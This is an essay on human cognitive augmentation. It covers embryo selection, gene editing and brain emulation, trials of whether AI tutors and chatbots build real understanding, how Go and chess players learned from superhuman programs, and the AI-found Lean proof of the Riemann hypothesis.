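A gain of five IQ points would hardly be noticeable in one person but could matter across a population. If every child in a generation gained five points and the spread of scores stayed the same, nearly three times as many would score above 145. That might speed up research considerably. But almost every couple would have to use IVF, and the extra high scorers would be like people who already exist, with much the same working memory.

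### Proposals for larger changes

Laboratories could in principle repeat embryo selection over many generations without waiting for anyone to grow up. They would turn stem cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and choose again. Shulman and Bostrom thought that making eggs and sperm from stem cells could allow very large changes. At 5 points a round, five rounds would add 25 points, or somewhat less because the embryos would become more alike.

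Scientists have bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells, and animal breeders have shown that repeated selection can change a trait enormously. But nobody has produced a child from human eggs made this way, let alone completed several rounds of selection. Breeders have also caused serious health problems by selecting hard for milk in dairy cattle and growth in chickens. And a polygenic score might become misleading after a few rounds, because researchers built it from data on ordinary people, and the new embryos would have combinations of variants that no ordinary person has.

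Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly, so a child could have variants that neither parent carries. By 2018, a scientist in China had edited embryos that became living children. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes a New York company, Origin Genomics, that is testing ways to repair disease-causing genes in embryos. Repairing one faulty gene is much easier than raising intelligence, which would take many edits. If each edit added 0.1 IQ points, a gain of 15 points would need 150 edits. Even if each edit had a 99% chance of causing no damage, the chance that all 150 would cause no damage is only about 22%.

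Editors also don't know which variants to change. A polygenic score often relies on markers, which are harmless variants that people tend to inherit along with a nearby variant that does affect the brain. Markers work well for selection because the chosen embryo gets the whole stretch of DNA, but editing the marker alone would do nothing. No one has yet shown that they can find enough of the variants that matter, or change them all safely in one embryo.

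Adults might prefer to edit their own brains. Researchers have used ultrasound to help genes pass from the blood into the brain, which may solve part of the delivery problem. Nobody has shown that editing can reach most of the neurons in a healthy adult's brain, or that it would make the person think better. One contributor to *We have to Upgrade*, an online discussion of augmentation, points out that much of the variation in ability comes from genes that act while the brain is first developing. Editing those genes at 40 would be too late to change that development. Genes that affect how neurons work throughout life are more promising targets, but how much of the variation they account for is uncertain.

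A very large gain would also be hard to interpret. IQ compares people with one another, so a score of 200 has no definite meaning when there is hardly anyone to compare it with. Adding up the effects of genetic variants might predict that a person would have an IQ of 200, but it can't be used to determine whether they could hold four chunks in mind or eight.

### Safety, consent and inequality

The main safety worry is that genetic variants affect more than one trait. Karavani and colleagues note that variants linked to higher IQ are also linked to a higher risk of autism and anorexia, though to a lower risk of most psychiatric disorders. Defenders of selection can reply that the parents might have had any of these embryos anyway, so the chosen child is unlikely to face a danger that ordinary children don't. Parents can also screen for these conditions, though this would reduce the gain in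 IQ. This is a good reply for one round of selection, but not for editing or many rounds, because both could produce people with combinations of genes that nobody has ever had.

Children can't consent to selection or editing, but this is true of ordinary conception too. With selection, a different choice would have produced a different child, so it is hard to say that the choice wronged the child who was born. An edited embryo would have existed without the edit, so a mistake could leave that child worse off, and the child might pass the mistake on. Selection can still do harm through expectations. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, argues that screening companies pressure parents to help their children compete from the beginning of life. A girl whose parents paid for a high score may find it hard to tell them she is failing mathematics. They would have little reason to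 be surprised, since Karavani and colleagues calculate that even with a considerably more accurate score than the one they used, the best of ten embryos from average parents would have about a one in four chance of growing up with a below-average IQ.

Inequality is a weak objection to present methods, but it would be a strong one to future methods with much larger effects. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, observes that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. An advantage of 2 or 3 points is small compared with what rich parents can already buy, such as good schools, but an advantage of 30 points would not be. Governments could pay for everyone to have the treatment, as some now do for IVF, but it still wouldn't be equally useful to everyone. Most of the research has used people of European ancestry, and Scientific American's *The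 Myth of the Designer Baby* warns that the predictions may not hold for anyone else.

Some people also object that selecting for intelligence revives eugenics, which led several countries to sterilise people by force in the early twentieth century. Supporters reply that parents now make the choice, not the state. The philosopher Julian Savulescu goes further, arguing that parents have a duty to select the best child they can. If many people came to believe that, parents who would rather not select might feel pressured to. Professional societies have so far objected on more practical grounds. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* (2026) lists several societies that consider the screening not ready for clinics.

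### The wait for a new generation

An embryo transferred this month would be born in 2027, turn 18 in 2045 and probably finish a PhD in the early 2050s. Improving the score cannot shorten this timeline. Repeated selection would take even longer, because researchers would first have to develop the method and show that it is safe.

Progress would also be slow because researchers would have to wait years to find out how an edited child had turned out, although they can test a score on adult siblings today. If the first attempt went slightly wrong, the people who benefited from the correction might not start work until the 2070s. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who favour augmenting people, want governments to halt AI development in the meantime.

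### Copying a brain

An emulation of an adult would not need to grow up. It would begin with everything the person knew when the scan took place. Making one requires three steps:

1. Scan. Technicians preserve the brain with chemicals after death, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice to produce a connectome, or wiring map.
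2. Model. Researchers work out how each neuron responds to its inputs and how strong each connection is, partly from recordings of living brains.
3. Run. A computer calculates the activity of the whole network from moment to moment, with a real or simulated body to supply sensations and carry out movements.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish an emulation from a simulation, which may give the right outputs for the wrong reasons. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or notice that it didn't.

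Their survey shows how quickly progress thins out as brains get larger.

| Animal | Wiring map | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | Complete, several times over | Reproduce basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | Complete | Predict how circuits for feeding and grooming respond |
| Young zebrafish | Whole brain photographed, checking under way | Reproduce some eye movements and responses to visual motion |
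| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | Cover parts of the cortex, with much of the wiring inferred |
| Human | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | Approach human scale, but without a real wiring map |

The cost of mapping a brain has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the roundworm to about $100 for recent work on zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. Much of the money has gone to paying people to correct the software's mistakes. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate of $7–21 billion for correcting the map of a single mouse brain, compared with $200–300 million for taking the photographs. Zanichelli and colleagues report that better AI has since brought the two costs much closer together.

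Modelling a brain may prove harder than mapping it. A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but it leaves out the exact strength of each connection and many properties of the neurons. Researchers could fill in some gaps by recording every neuron in a living brain, but nobody has recorded even 90% of an animal's neurons at once in enough detail to catch each spike. Such recording may never be possible in large brains. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to use small animals to learn how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure, then apply the same rules to mammals.

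A wiring map of a fruit fly's brain is enough to simulate some simple behaviours, but it doesn't show how the connections change with experience. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the brain in which every neuron had identical properties and the strength of a connection depended only on its number of synapses, the contact points between neurons. The model still produced simple behaviours. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of 139,255 fly neurons to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. But Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) notes that this fly can't form memories, because the model's connections are fixed.

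*5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord that Google and the Janelia research campus published in September 2026. Within days of its publication, people were posting videos of virtual flies playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examines how these demonstrations worked and says that "we have not uploaded flies". The virtual fly in the Beat Saber demonstration was trained on one track of the game, couldn't play any other and made little use of visual input. In other demonstrations, software added to the wiring map produced most of the behaviour.

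Learning, as well as size, would make people harder to emulate than flies. Mineault explains that wiring is much the same from one fly to the next and largely determines what a fly does, whereas the mammalian cortex depends much more on learning. An emulated mathematician would remember mathematics only if its connections had the right strengths, and could learn more only if those connections could change. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests that a human emulation is probably a few decades away.

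### Would an emulated person still be human?

Suppose a mathematician agrees to a brain scan at the end of her life, and the emulation wakes up with her memories. Some philosophers would say that she has survived, because her memory and character make her the same person. Others would say that she died and a computer is now running a copy. The second view has some support, because the computer could run two copies, which would soon disagree about things and couldn't both be her.

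We can decide whether the emulation's understanding would be human without settling this. An accurate copy would think with the same concepts as she did, hold about four chunks in mind and make the same kinds of mistake. It seems reasonable to count it as a human mind, and as an augmented one if it ran faster. At a thousand times her old speed, it could study a machine's proof for what felt like a century and finish in about five weeks. That would remove much of the machine's advantage in speed, but it wouldn't help with a proof that required holding eight ideas in mind at once.

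Engineers might then try to enlarge the emulation's working memory. This should be easier than operating on a living brain because they could save the old version and restore it, but they would be experimenting on what may well be a conscious person. If they succeeded, the emulation might see how the eight ideas fit together. Its former colleagues, who can hold only four ideas in mind at once, might find its explanation as hard to follow as the machine's.

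## Do AI tools make their users understand more, or only perform better?

AI models are external tools that anyone with a phone can already use, without surgery or waiting for a new generation to be born. They clearly help people produce better work. To find out whether they also help people understand more, researchers have to test users again without the tool.

### Thinking with tools

Hardly anyone thinks unaided. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart pointed out that someone with a normal brain and senses, but no experience of our culture, couldn't drive through traffic or request a book from a library. He sorted what this person lacks into four parts. Artefacts are physical objects, such as pencils and computers. Language includes the concepts that people use to model the world, as well as the symbols for them. Methodology means the procedures people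 follow, and training makes people good at using the other three. Engelbart concluded that ability belongs to the whole system of trained person, artefacts, language and methods.

Engelbart argued that people can take only small mental steps, and that they solve large problems because the rest of the system breaks them into such steps. Improving one simple step can therefore change much more complicated work. He imagined a writing machine with a stylus that could copy passages from old drafts into new ones. The machine would only save retyping, but that would let its user put down thoughts in any order, rearrange them quickly and keep track of a more complicated argument.

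Place-value numerals are a good example of a notation that can do this. Suppose a Roman merchant sells 23 jars of oil at 47 coins each. In the simplest Roman numerals, the merchant has to multiply XXXXVII by XXIII. One method is to multiply each of the seven symbols in the first number by each of the five in the second. This gives 35 small products (8 Cs, 2 Ls, 16 Xs, 3 Vs and 6 Is), which the merchant must then collect into MLXXXI, so a real merchant would probably have used a counting board instead.

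In our numerals, the position of a digit shows whether it counts ones, tens or hundreds, so the same sum needs only four products:

47 × 23 = (40 × 20) + (40 × 3) + (7 × 20) + (7 × 3) = 800 + 120 + 140 + 21 = 1,081

Each product involves only two digits and their places, which is well within anyone's working memory. The notation also helps with what-if questions. If the merchant sold ten more jars, the takings would rise by 470, which we can see by writing a zero after 47. A pocket calculator gives the answer faster, but its user would have to enter another calculation to find out about the extra jars.

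In 2017 Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen argued that AI should give people new concepts to think with, as well as answers. In one of their examples, a neural network trained on many fonts lets a designer make any typeface bolder by moving along a scale. Thickening every stroke equally would spoil the letters, so type designers make subtler changes, some of which the network learned. A designer who experiments with the tool might learn what boldness involves and keep using the idea without the tool.

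The "extended mind" thesis, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998, is bolder. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to know in a notebook. To visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address, while another visitor, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. They considered it important that Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. He had also accepted the information when he wrote it down, though they were less sure that this was necessary.

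If a notebook can hold Otto's beliefs, perhaps an AI model can hold part of its user's understanding. Testing the user without the model would then be as unfair as testing Otto without his notebook.

### Tests with the tool switched off

A test that people take while using a tool can only measure performance. In *Calculating Cognitive Augmentation*, Fulbright (2022) gave 46 students ten minutes to think of ways to stop broken clay targets from harming the grass at a shooting range. Some students also received a list of hints, such as "use a disposable object". Their "cognitive accuracy" was 74% higher than the other students', meaning that more of their answers were of the kind Fulbright preferred. Fulbright had chosen the hints to encourage those answers.

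Fulbright also describes an "augmentation factor", the machine's share of the mental work divided by the person's. A student who pastes an essay question into a chatbot and hands in the result would have a very high augmentation factor. *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963) had defined augmentation more strictly, as a greater ability both to comprehend a problem and to solve it.

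*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) tested comprehension more directly, in a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, about fifty maths classes each had four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic the class had already covered, then pupils practised on set problems and took a closed-book exam with very similar ones.

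The classes differed only in what pupils could use during practice. Some had just their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like the ChatGPT of the time. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same AI model but had instructions to give hints instead of answers. The researchers also gave GPT Tutor the correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes. The table gives average marks out of 100, adjusted for differences such as pupils' earlier grades.

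| Help during practice | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice marks by 48% but lowered exam marks by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice marks, and its safeguards prevented the drop in exam marks, but its users did no better in the exam than pupils who had practised with a textbook.

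The pupils' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" The model answered correctly only 51% of the time. On problems it often got wrong, pupils' practice marks fell sharply, but their marks for the matching exam problems changed much less. Bastani and colleagues think that using the chatbot as a "crutch", without working through the problems themselves, harmed pupils more than being misled by its mistakes. If so, today's more accurate models would raise practice marks further but do little for exam marks.

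A trial at Harvard had a much better result. According to Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller studied 194 students in an introductory physics course. One group had a lesson in class, with group work and an instructor, while the other had a parallel lesson at home with an AI tutor. The groups swapped the following week. Students averaged 4.4 on the test after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class. They gained about twice as much from the AI lesson, which implies that they would have scored about 2.8 beforehand.

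The AI tutor did well against a strong alternative, since the physics course already used research-based teaching methods. But students with the tutor could work at their own pace, which may explain some of the difference. The comparison covered only two lessons, so it can't show how much students remembered months later.

The two trials also used AI for different purposes. Kestin and Miller's tutor introduced unfamiliar material, following instructions they had written for each lesson. The Turkish pupils had already been introduced to the topic and needed to practise it, and a chatbot can easily do that work for them.

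Walker, Fesler and colleagues review the wider research in Stanford's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026). Of the 1,686 papers collected, they and an earlier Stanford review identified only 52 that could test cause and effect. Students were more likely to learn when they used AI to understand new material than when they used it to produce work, but neither use helped consistently. Much of the evidence comes from university students, and it doesn't show whether any gains last. Schwartz's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) reports that almost all the findings came with caveats.

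Other summaries are far more positive, but they are hard to trust. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, describes 39 papers that each pooled earlier studies of AI in education and reported substantial benefits. Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor, audited 14 of the papers and found impossible statistics and invented references. In one of the underlying studies, one group of nursing students spent three hours a week with an instructor using AI, while the comparison group had no study sessions.

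### Which uses help?

A student can use AI to finish an assignment without doing the thinking it was meant to require. Walker and colleagues describe a trial in which 24 Canadian students wrote a program using either ChatGPT or ordinary online resources. ChatGPT helped the beginners write better programs, but they didn't understand the programs any better. In another trial, 22 programmers worked with either an AI coding assistant or a human partner, then repeated the tasks alone about a week later. Performance fell more among those who had worked with the AI. Both trials were small, so they are weak evidence on their own.

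A study of an online maths platform suggests the same thing happens outside experiments. Students can easily paste the platform's text problems into a chatbot, but its graph problems are harder to enter. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time practising the text problems than the graph problems. They also did relatively worse on text problems in supervised tests, where using AI would have been difficult. FutureEd quotes one of the researchers, Rismanchian, who called this "cognitive surrender" and worried that it might also be happening in writing and science.

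The results are more encouraging when students use AI for explanations. Contractor and Reyes asked 211 American undergraduates to learn about an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay on it, using either AI or traditional resources. The AI group knew more about the topic immediately afterwards and a week later. Within that group, students who mainly asked for explanations kept more of their gains than those who mainly asked for drafts. But students chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more interested in learning.

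Immediate answers can help students learn more than hints do. Cao and colleagues studied 199 American college students, some of whom immediately received the correct answer and an explanation from GPT-5 during practice. Others received encouragement and hints first, and had to put in more effort before they saw the answer. The students who saw the answer immediately did better on the later test.

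A possible explanation is that Cao's students received the answers as feedback on their own work, whereas the Turkish pupils could ask for an answer before trying the problem. But two other trials found no significant benefit from making students try first or from offering help before they asked for it. An attempt may not help much if the student types something only to unlock the AI.

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), the earlier Stanford review, discusses the related idea from psychology of "desirable difficulties". These are challenges that make practice feel less effective and lower immediate scores, but help people remember the material and use it elsewhere. Cao's result shows that not every difficulty is desirable. Guessing what a vague hint means may take a lot of effort without teaching the student much about the subject.

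A trial with American middle-school pupils suggests a more promising kind of difficulty. Adding an AI tutor to their maths software improved their results on practised material only when the software required three correct answers in a row before they moved on. The rule presumably kept them working until they could do the problems, instead of letting them stop once the AI's explanation seemed clear.

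### Feeling that you understand

People are often poor judges of whether they have understood an explanation. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how each device worked and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell because they discovered gaps in their knowledge while explaining. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. They suggested that people may mistake what they could work out by looking at a device for what they already know.

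Easy access to information may encourage the same mistake. In 2015 Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Keil found that people who had just searched the internet for explanations became more confident that they could explain unrelated things they had not looked up. A chatbot might have a stronger effect, since it can answer a follow-up question before its user notices what they don't understand.

In 2024, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett applied this idea to scientific research. They warned that scientists who rely on AI may think they understand a subject more deeply than they do. Scientists may also believe they are considering every promising hypothesis when they are only considering those that AI tools can test, or that a tool is objective when it reflects the views of the people who built it and supplied its data. Scientists could then produce more results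 while understanding less. Messeri and Crockett described a risk and didn't measure how often scientists make these mistakes.

The school trials show that students can misjudge what they learn from AI. Bastani and colleagues found that pupils who had used GPT Base got lower exam marks but didn't think they had done worse or learned less. Those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better, but they hadn't. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that even high-achieving students were too optimistic. In a German trial, 50 trainee teachers analysed physics data with either a chatbot or Excel. The chatbot users enjoyed the work more and thought the method more effective, but they learned no more than the Excel users.

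None of these trials compared a fluent explanation with a clumsy one of the same content, so they don't show that fluency caused the overconfidence. Kestin and Miller's students found the AI lessons more engaging and also learned more from them, so enjoyment isn't a bad sign in itself. But a student's impression of having learned something is unreliable, and trying to explain the idea with the chatbot closed is a better test.

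Designers could also build tools that leave more of the reasoning to the user. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, criticises systems that "recommend and defend", giving a conclusion and then explaining how they reached it. The explanation doesn't necessarily help users reason about the problem themselves. Koon prefers tools that set out the evidence for and against each option and let the user draw the conclusion. Thinking about a question first may also make users more sceptical of AI. In one trial of 42 American undergraduates, those who had to answer before consulting AI found it less credible than those who could use it freely.

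### Is it enough to be able to ask?

A defender of the extended mind could object that all these tests measure the wrong thing, because adults rarely have to work without their tools and nobody thinks less of a mathematician for needing paper. The objection is good if the aim is performance but less convincing if the aim is understanding, as a simple problem shows.

Suppose a farmer has 40 metres of fencing and wants to build the largest possible rectangular pen for her goats. A chatbot tells her to make it 10 metres square, which gives an area of 100 square metres. It also explains why. If she makes one pair of sides d metres longer, she has to make the other pair d metres shorter, and the area becomes:

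(10 + d) × (10 − d) = 100 − d²

Any other rectangle is therefore smaller. The farmer finds this perfectly clear and builds the pen.

The next year she buys another 40 metres of fencing for a pen against the long wall of her barn, so she needs to fence only three sides. She remembers that a square is best, so she makes each side 13.3 metres long and gets about 178 square metres. A pen 20 metres long and 10 metres deep would have given her 200 square metres.

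The chatbot could easily have told her this, but she didn't ask because she didn't realise that the wall changed the answer. The original explanation depended on each extra metre in one direction shortening the other by a metre. With the wall, each extra metre of depth shortens the length by two metres, because two fenced sides get longer and only one gets shorter. People who understand a result can still overlook something like this, so a single mistake doesn't prove much. But if she couldn't explain the difference even after someone pointed out the wall, she never understood why the square was best.

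Together, the farmer and the chatbot could answer any question about the pen that the farmer thought to ask, so the defender might reply that the pair understood the problem, much as ability belongs to Engelbart's whole system. But Otto knows when he needs an address, while the farmer had to realise for herself that there was something to ask, as would someone whose implant only answers questions.

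An assistant that watched her measure and warned her about the wall would fix this. The pair would then build the best pen every time, and we could reasonably say that the system as a whole understood pens. But the farmer would still be unable to say why 20 by 10 was best, so the system's understanding wouldn't show that she understood it. If we counted the assistant's abilities as hers, we would also have to say that a patient understands medicine when a good doctor is always on call.

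The chatbot could help her more by giving her an idea she could keep, as Carter and Nielsen recommend. For example, it could suggest imagining a mirror image of the pen on the other side of the wall. The two pens make one large rectangle with 80 metres of fencing around it. The largest such rectangle is a square with 20-metre sides, so her half should be 20 metres by 10.

She can then test herself on a new case, such as a pen in the corner between two long walls. Reflecting it in both walls gives four copies with 160 metres of fencing around them. The best shape is a square with 40-metre sides, so her quarter should be 20 metres by 20. If she can work this out without her phone, she understands the problem, even though the idea came from a machine.

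## What have people managed to learn from machines that surpass them?

The chatbot that helped the farmer passed on geometry that people have known for more than two thousand years. Learning is harder when a machine is better at the subject than any human, because no teacher can say which parts of its output matter or notice that a student has learned the wrong lesson. Go and chess players have been in this position for years, and mathematicians are just getting used to it.

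### Go players after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 looked like a mistake to some commentators but turned out to be excellent.

In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published a study of how professional play had changed since then. They collected 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have made. If the two chances were 51% and 54%, the player's move was 3 percentage points worse than the program's.

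The quality of professional players' moves changed little for more than sixty years, then rose soon after superhuman programs appeared. Players also began to try more moves that had never appeared in recorded games, and these tended to be better than the new moves of earlier decades.

Go professionals can't consult a program during a tournament game, so Shin's results measure what people can do without help, as the Turkish pupils' exam marks do. Unlike the pupils, the Go players improved. A likely reason is that a professional usually chooses a move first and looks at the program's evaluation later.

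Shin's study used a program to judge the quality of moves, so a "better" move partly means a more computer-like one. This standard is reasonable because such programs beat everybody, but it would miss any good human idea that the program undervalued. The study also had no comparison group of professionals without access to programs, and players might have memorised the programs' usual openings without understanding them.

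At least one change went beyond memorising. Before AlphaGo, teachers told beginners not to invade an opponent's corner early in the game. The invader gained a small territory, but the opponent gained a wall of stones facing the rest of the board, and most players thought the wall was worth more. Superhuman programs invade corners early and often, and they leave out an exchange of moves that ended the textbook sequence.

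Professionals compared the two versions and worked out that the missing exchange had been helping the opponent by making the wall solid. Without it, the wall has weak points that the invader can attack later. A player who understands this can explain why the early invasion works and when it would be a bad idea, for instance when the opponent has stones nearby to support the wall. The players reached this understanding without any explanation from the program, though they still lose to it.

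### Teaching grandmasters an idea from inside AlphaZero

Go players had to infer ideas from the programs' moves. In a study published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to extract ideas directly from a program and teach them to people. They used AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained to play chess without any human games. For every position, AlphaZero's neural network produces a long list of numbers and uses them to evaluate the position and suggest moves. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in this list, meaning a set of weights, one for each number, that gives a high weighted total whenever the concept applies.

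They found and filtered these directions in three steps.

1. Find a direction. The researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose in a position with lines that it considered and rejected. They looked for weights w that satisfied this condition all the way along each line, where a is the activity:

   w · a(chosen) > w · a(rejected)

The dot means to multiply each number by its weight and add the results. Suppose the activity had only three numbers: 4, 1 and 2 for the chosen line, and 1, 3 and 2 for the rejected one. Weights of 1, 0 and 0 would give totals of 4 and 1. The method favours weights that are mostly zero, so that each concept involves as few of the numbers as possible.

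2. See whether another program can learn it. The researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that scored highly for the concept. They kept the concept only if the weaker version then chose the stronger one's moves more often in new positions of the same kind. Most candidates failed.

3. See whether it is new. The researchers compared AlphaZero's activity on its own games with its activity on human games. They kept a direction if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than patterns from human games could.

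Four leading grandmasters then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. They first looked for the best move in a set of positions without help. Next they saw AlphaZero's answers, including the lines of play it had calculated, but no description of the concepts in words. Finally they tried new positions that used the same concepts. All four scored higher than they had on the first set, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

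This is encouraging but weak evidence. Each test had only about a dozen positions, so a gain of 6 points amounts to roughly one more correct move. There was no comparison group, so the grandmasters might have improved as much by studying AlphaZero's answers to unrelated positions and learning to expect strange moves. The final positions may also have been easier than the first ones. The grandmasters didn't have to explain their choices, so a correct move doesn't prove that they grasped the concept. Nobody tested whether they remembered it months later or used it in a game.

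Schut and colleagues' method may prove more important than their result. They tested concepts on a program in place of a human student and kept only the most teachable ones, so they needed very little of the grandmasters' time. An implant designer who wanted to write ideas into the brain would have to question a person after every attempt.

The grandmasters' new concepts had no names, which made them hard to discuss or pass on. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in 2025 that people will need new words for machine concepts, because these differ from human concepts and existing words fit only the human ones. They added an invented word to a language model by adjusting only the numbers that represent the word inside the model, until a prompt containing it produced the right kind of answer, such as one of a certain length.

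That experiment mostly taught a machine ideas that people already had. In a follow-up the same year, researchers asked models to define such words in ordinary English, then tested each definition by putting it in a prompt in place of the word. Some definitions passed this test but would be useless to a person, because they relied on words with no apparent connection to the concept.

Chess players treat a "fork", an attack on two pieces at once, as a single chunk because they have seen hundreds of them. Even if one of AlphaZero's concepts had a good name, players would need similar practice before they could treat it as a chunk.

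### What the Riemann checks established

A grandmaster gains something by learning a winning move, even without knowing why it wins, but mathematicians usually want to know why a result is true. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that comparisons with chess became common in September, when OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster called it a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis two months later is a better test of what people can learn from machines, because it came with no readable explanation.

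The hypothesis limits how much the number of primes below a given point can differ from a smooth estimate. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the standard estimate can't be wrong by more than about 1.1 million. It guarantees similar accuracy however far one counts.

Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who found the proof with Claude, released it as about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Torres, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four.

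1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? Yes. Mathlib already contained the statement, and experts in number theory had vetted it.
2. Does Lean accept the code without errors? Dozens of people ran it and reported that it did.
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not one that merely looks like it? Two independent programs compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement and found that they matched exactly.
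4. Could the proof exploit a bug in Lean? Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them come with their own proofs, based on standard set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of these checkers verified the whole proof in under 28 minutes. But it checked only that each step follows and did not explain the proof. Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in *After the heroes*, McBurnett, 2026). Alpöge himself had not yet mastered large parts of the mathematics the proof uses.

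A human proof released on the same day had the opposite problem. People could read it, but it didn't prove the theorem. Alessandro Masullo had written 940 pages without AI, and an expert had been reading them for months. Readers using AI models reported problems within about eight hours of publication. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents then translated the manuscript into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and one crucial step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

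Mathematicians could use the Riemann result at once without understanding its proof. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, explains that they had already proved hundreds of theorems of the form "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...". All of these became unconditional on the day the checks finished.

### How long would it take to read?

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same theorems. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the new proof passed all the checks a day later. The proof has a compact edition and one meant for readers. The table assumes five seconds a line and a 2,000-hour working year.

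| Version | Lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 million | 23,600 hours, or about 12 working years |
| Readable edition | 300,000 | 417 hours, or about 10 working weeks |
| Compact edition | 76,000 | 106 hours, or under 3 working weeks |

In five days, the estimated reading time fell from a large part of a career to less than a month. But the edition meant for readers is four times as long as the compact one, so the shortest version isn't the clearest. The estimates assume five seconds a line, which is optimistic for anyone who has to look up the definitions.

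Someone who read every line might still not understand the proof. A much easier theorem shows why. If we add up odd numbers, starting from 1, we always get a square:

1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 = 4²

The usual proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the first n odd numbers add up to n². The next odd number is 2n + 1, and adding it gives n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², so the pattern continues. Each step is easy to check, but a reader may finish the proof without understanding why odd numbers add up to squares.

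We can turn a square with n dots on each side into the next square by adding a row of n dots along the top, a column of n down one side and one dot in the corner. That adds 2n + 1 dots, which is always an odd number. We can use the same idea to find which numbers add up to cubes. Starting from 1, we add the number of small blocks needed to turn each cube into the next, which is 7, then 19, then 37. For example, 1 + 7 + 19 = 27, or 3³.

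A line of Lean is often just an instruction to do some routine algebra, and the reader learns only that the algebra worked. Mathematicians want the Riemann proof to give them an explanation like the one the square of dots gives, though the proof may not contain one.

### What people can explain so far

The broad plan of the proof is already fairly clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Naskręcki, 2026) divides it into 14 components, which carry out three main steps. These steps concern the zeta function, whose input is a point on a plane. The points where the function equals zero determine how far the primes stray from the estimate, and the Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all the zeros that matter lie on one vertical line.

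The last step is the easiest. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line, so if there are none to the right, there are none to the left. The step before that rules out zeros on the right. Any such zero would make a certain running total over the primes exceed a ceiling, so it is enough to prove that the total stays below the ceiling over long enough stretches.

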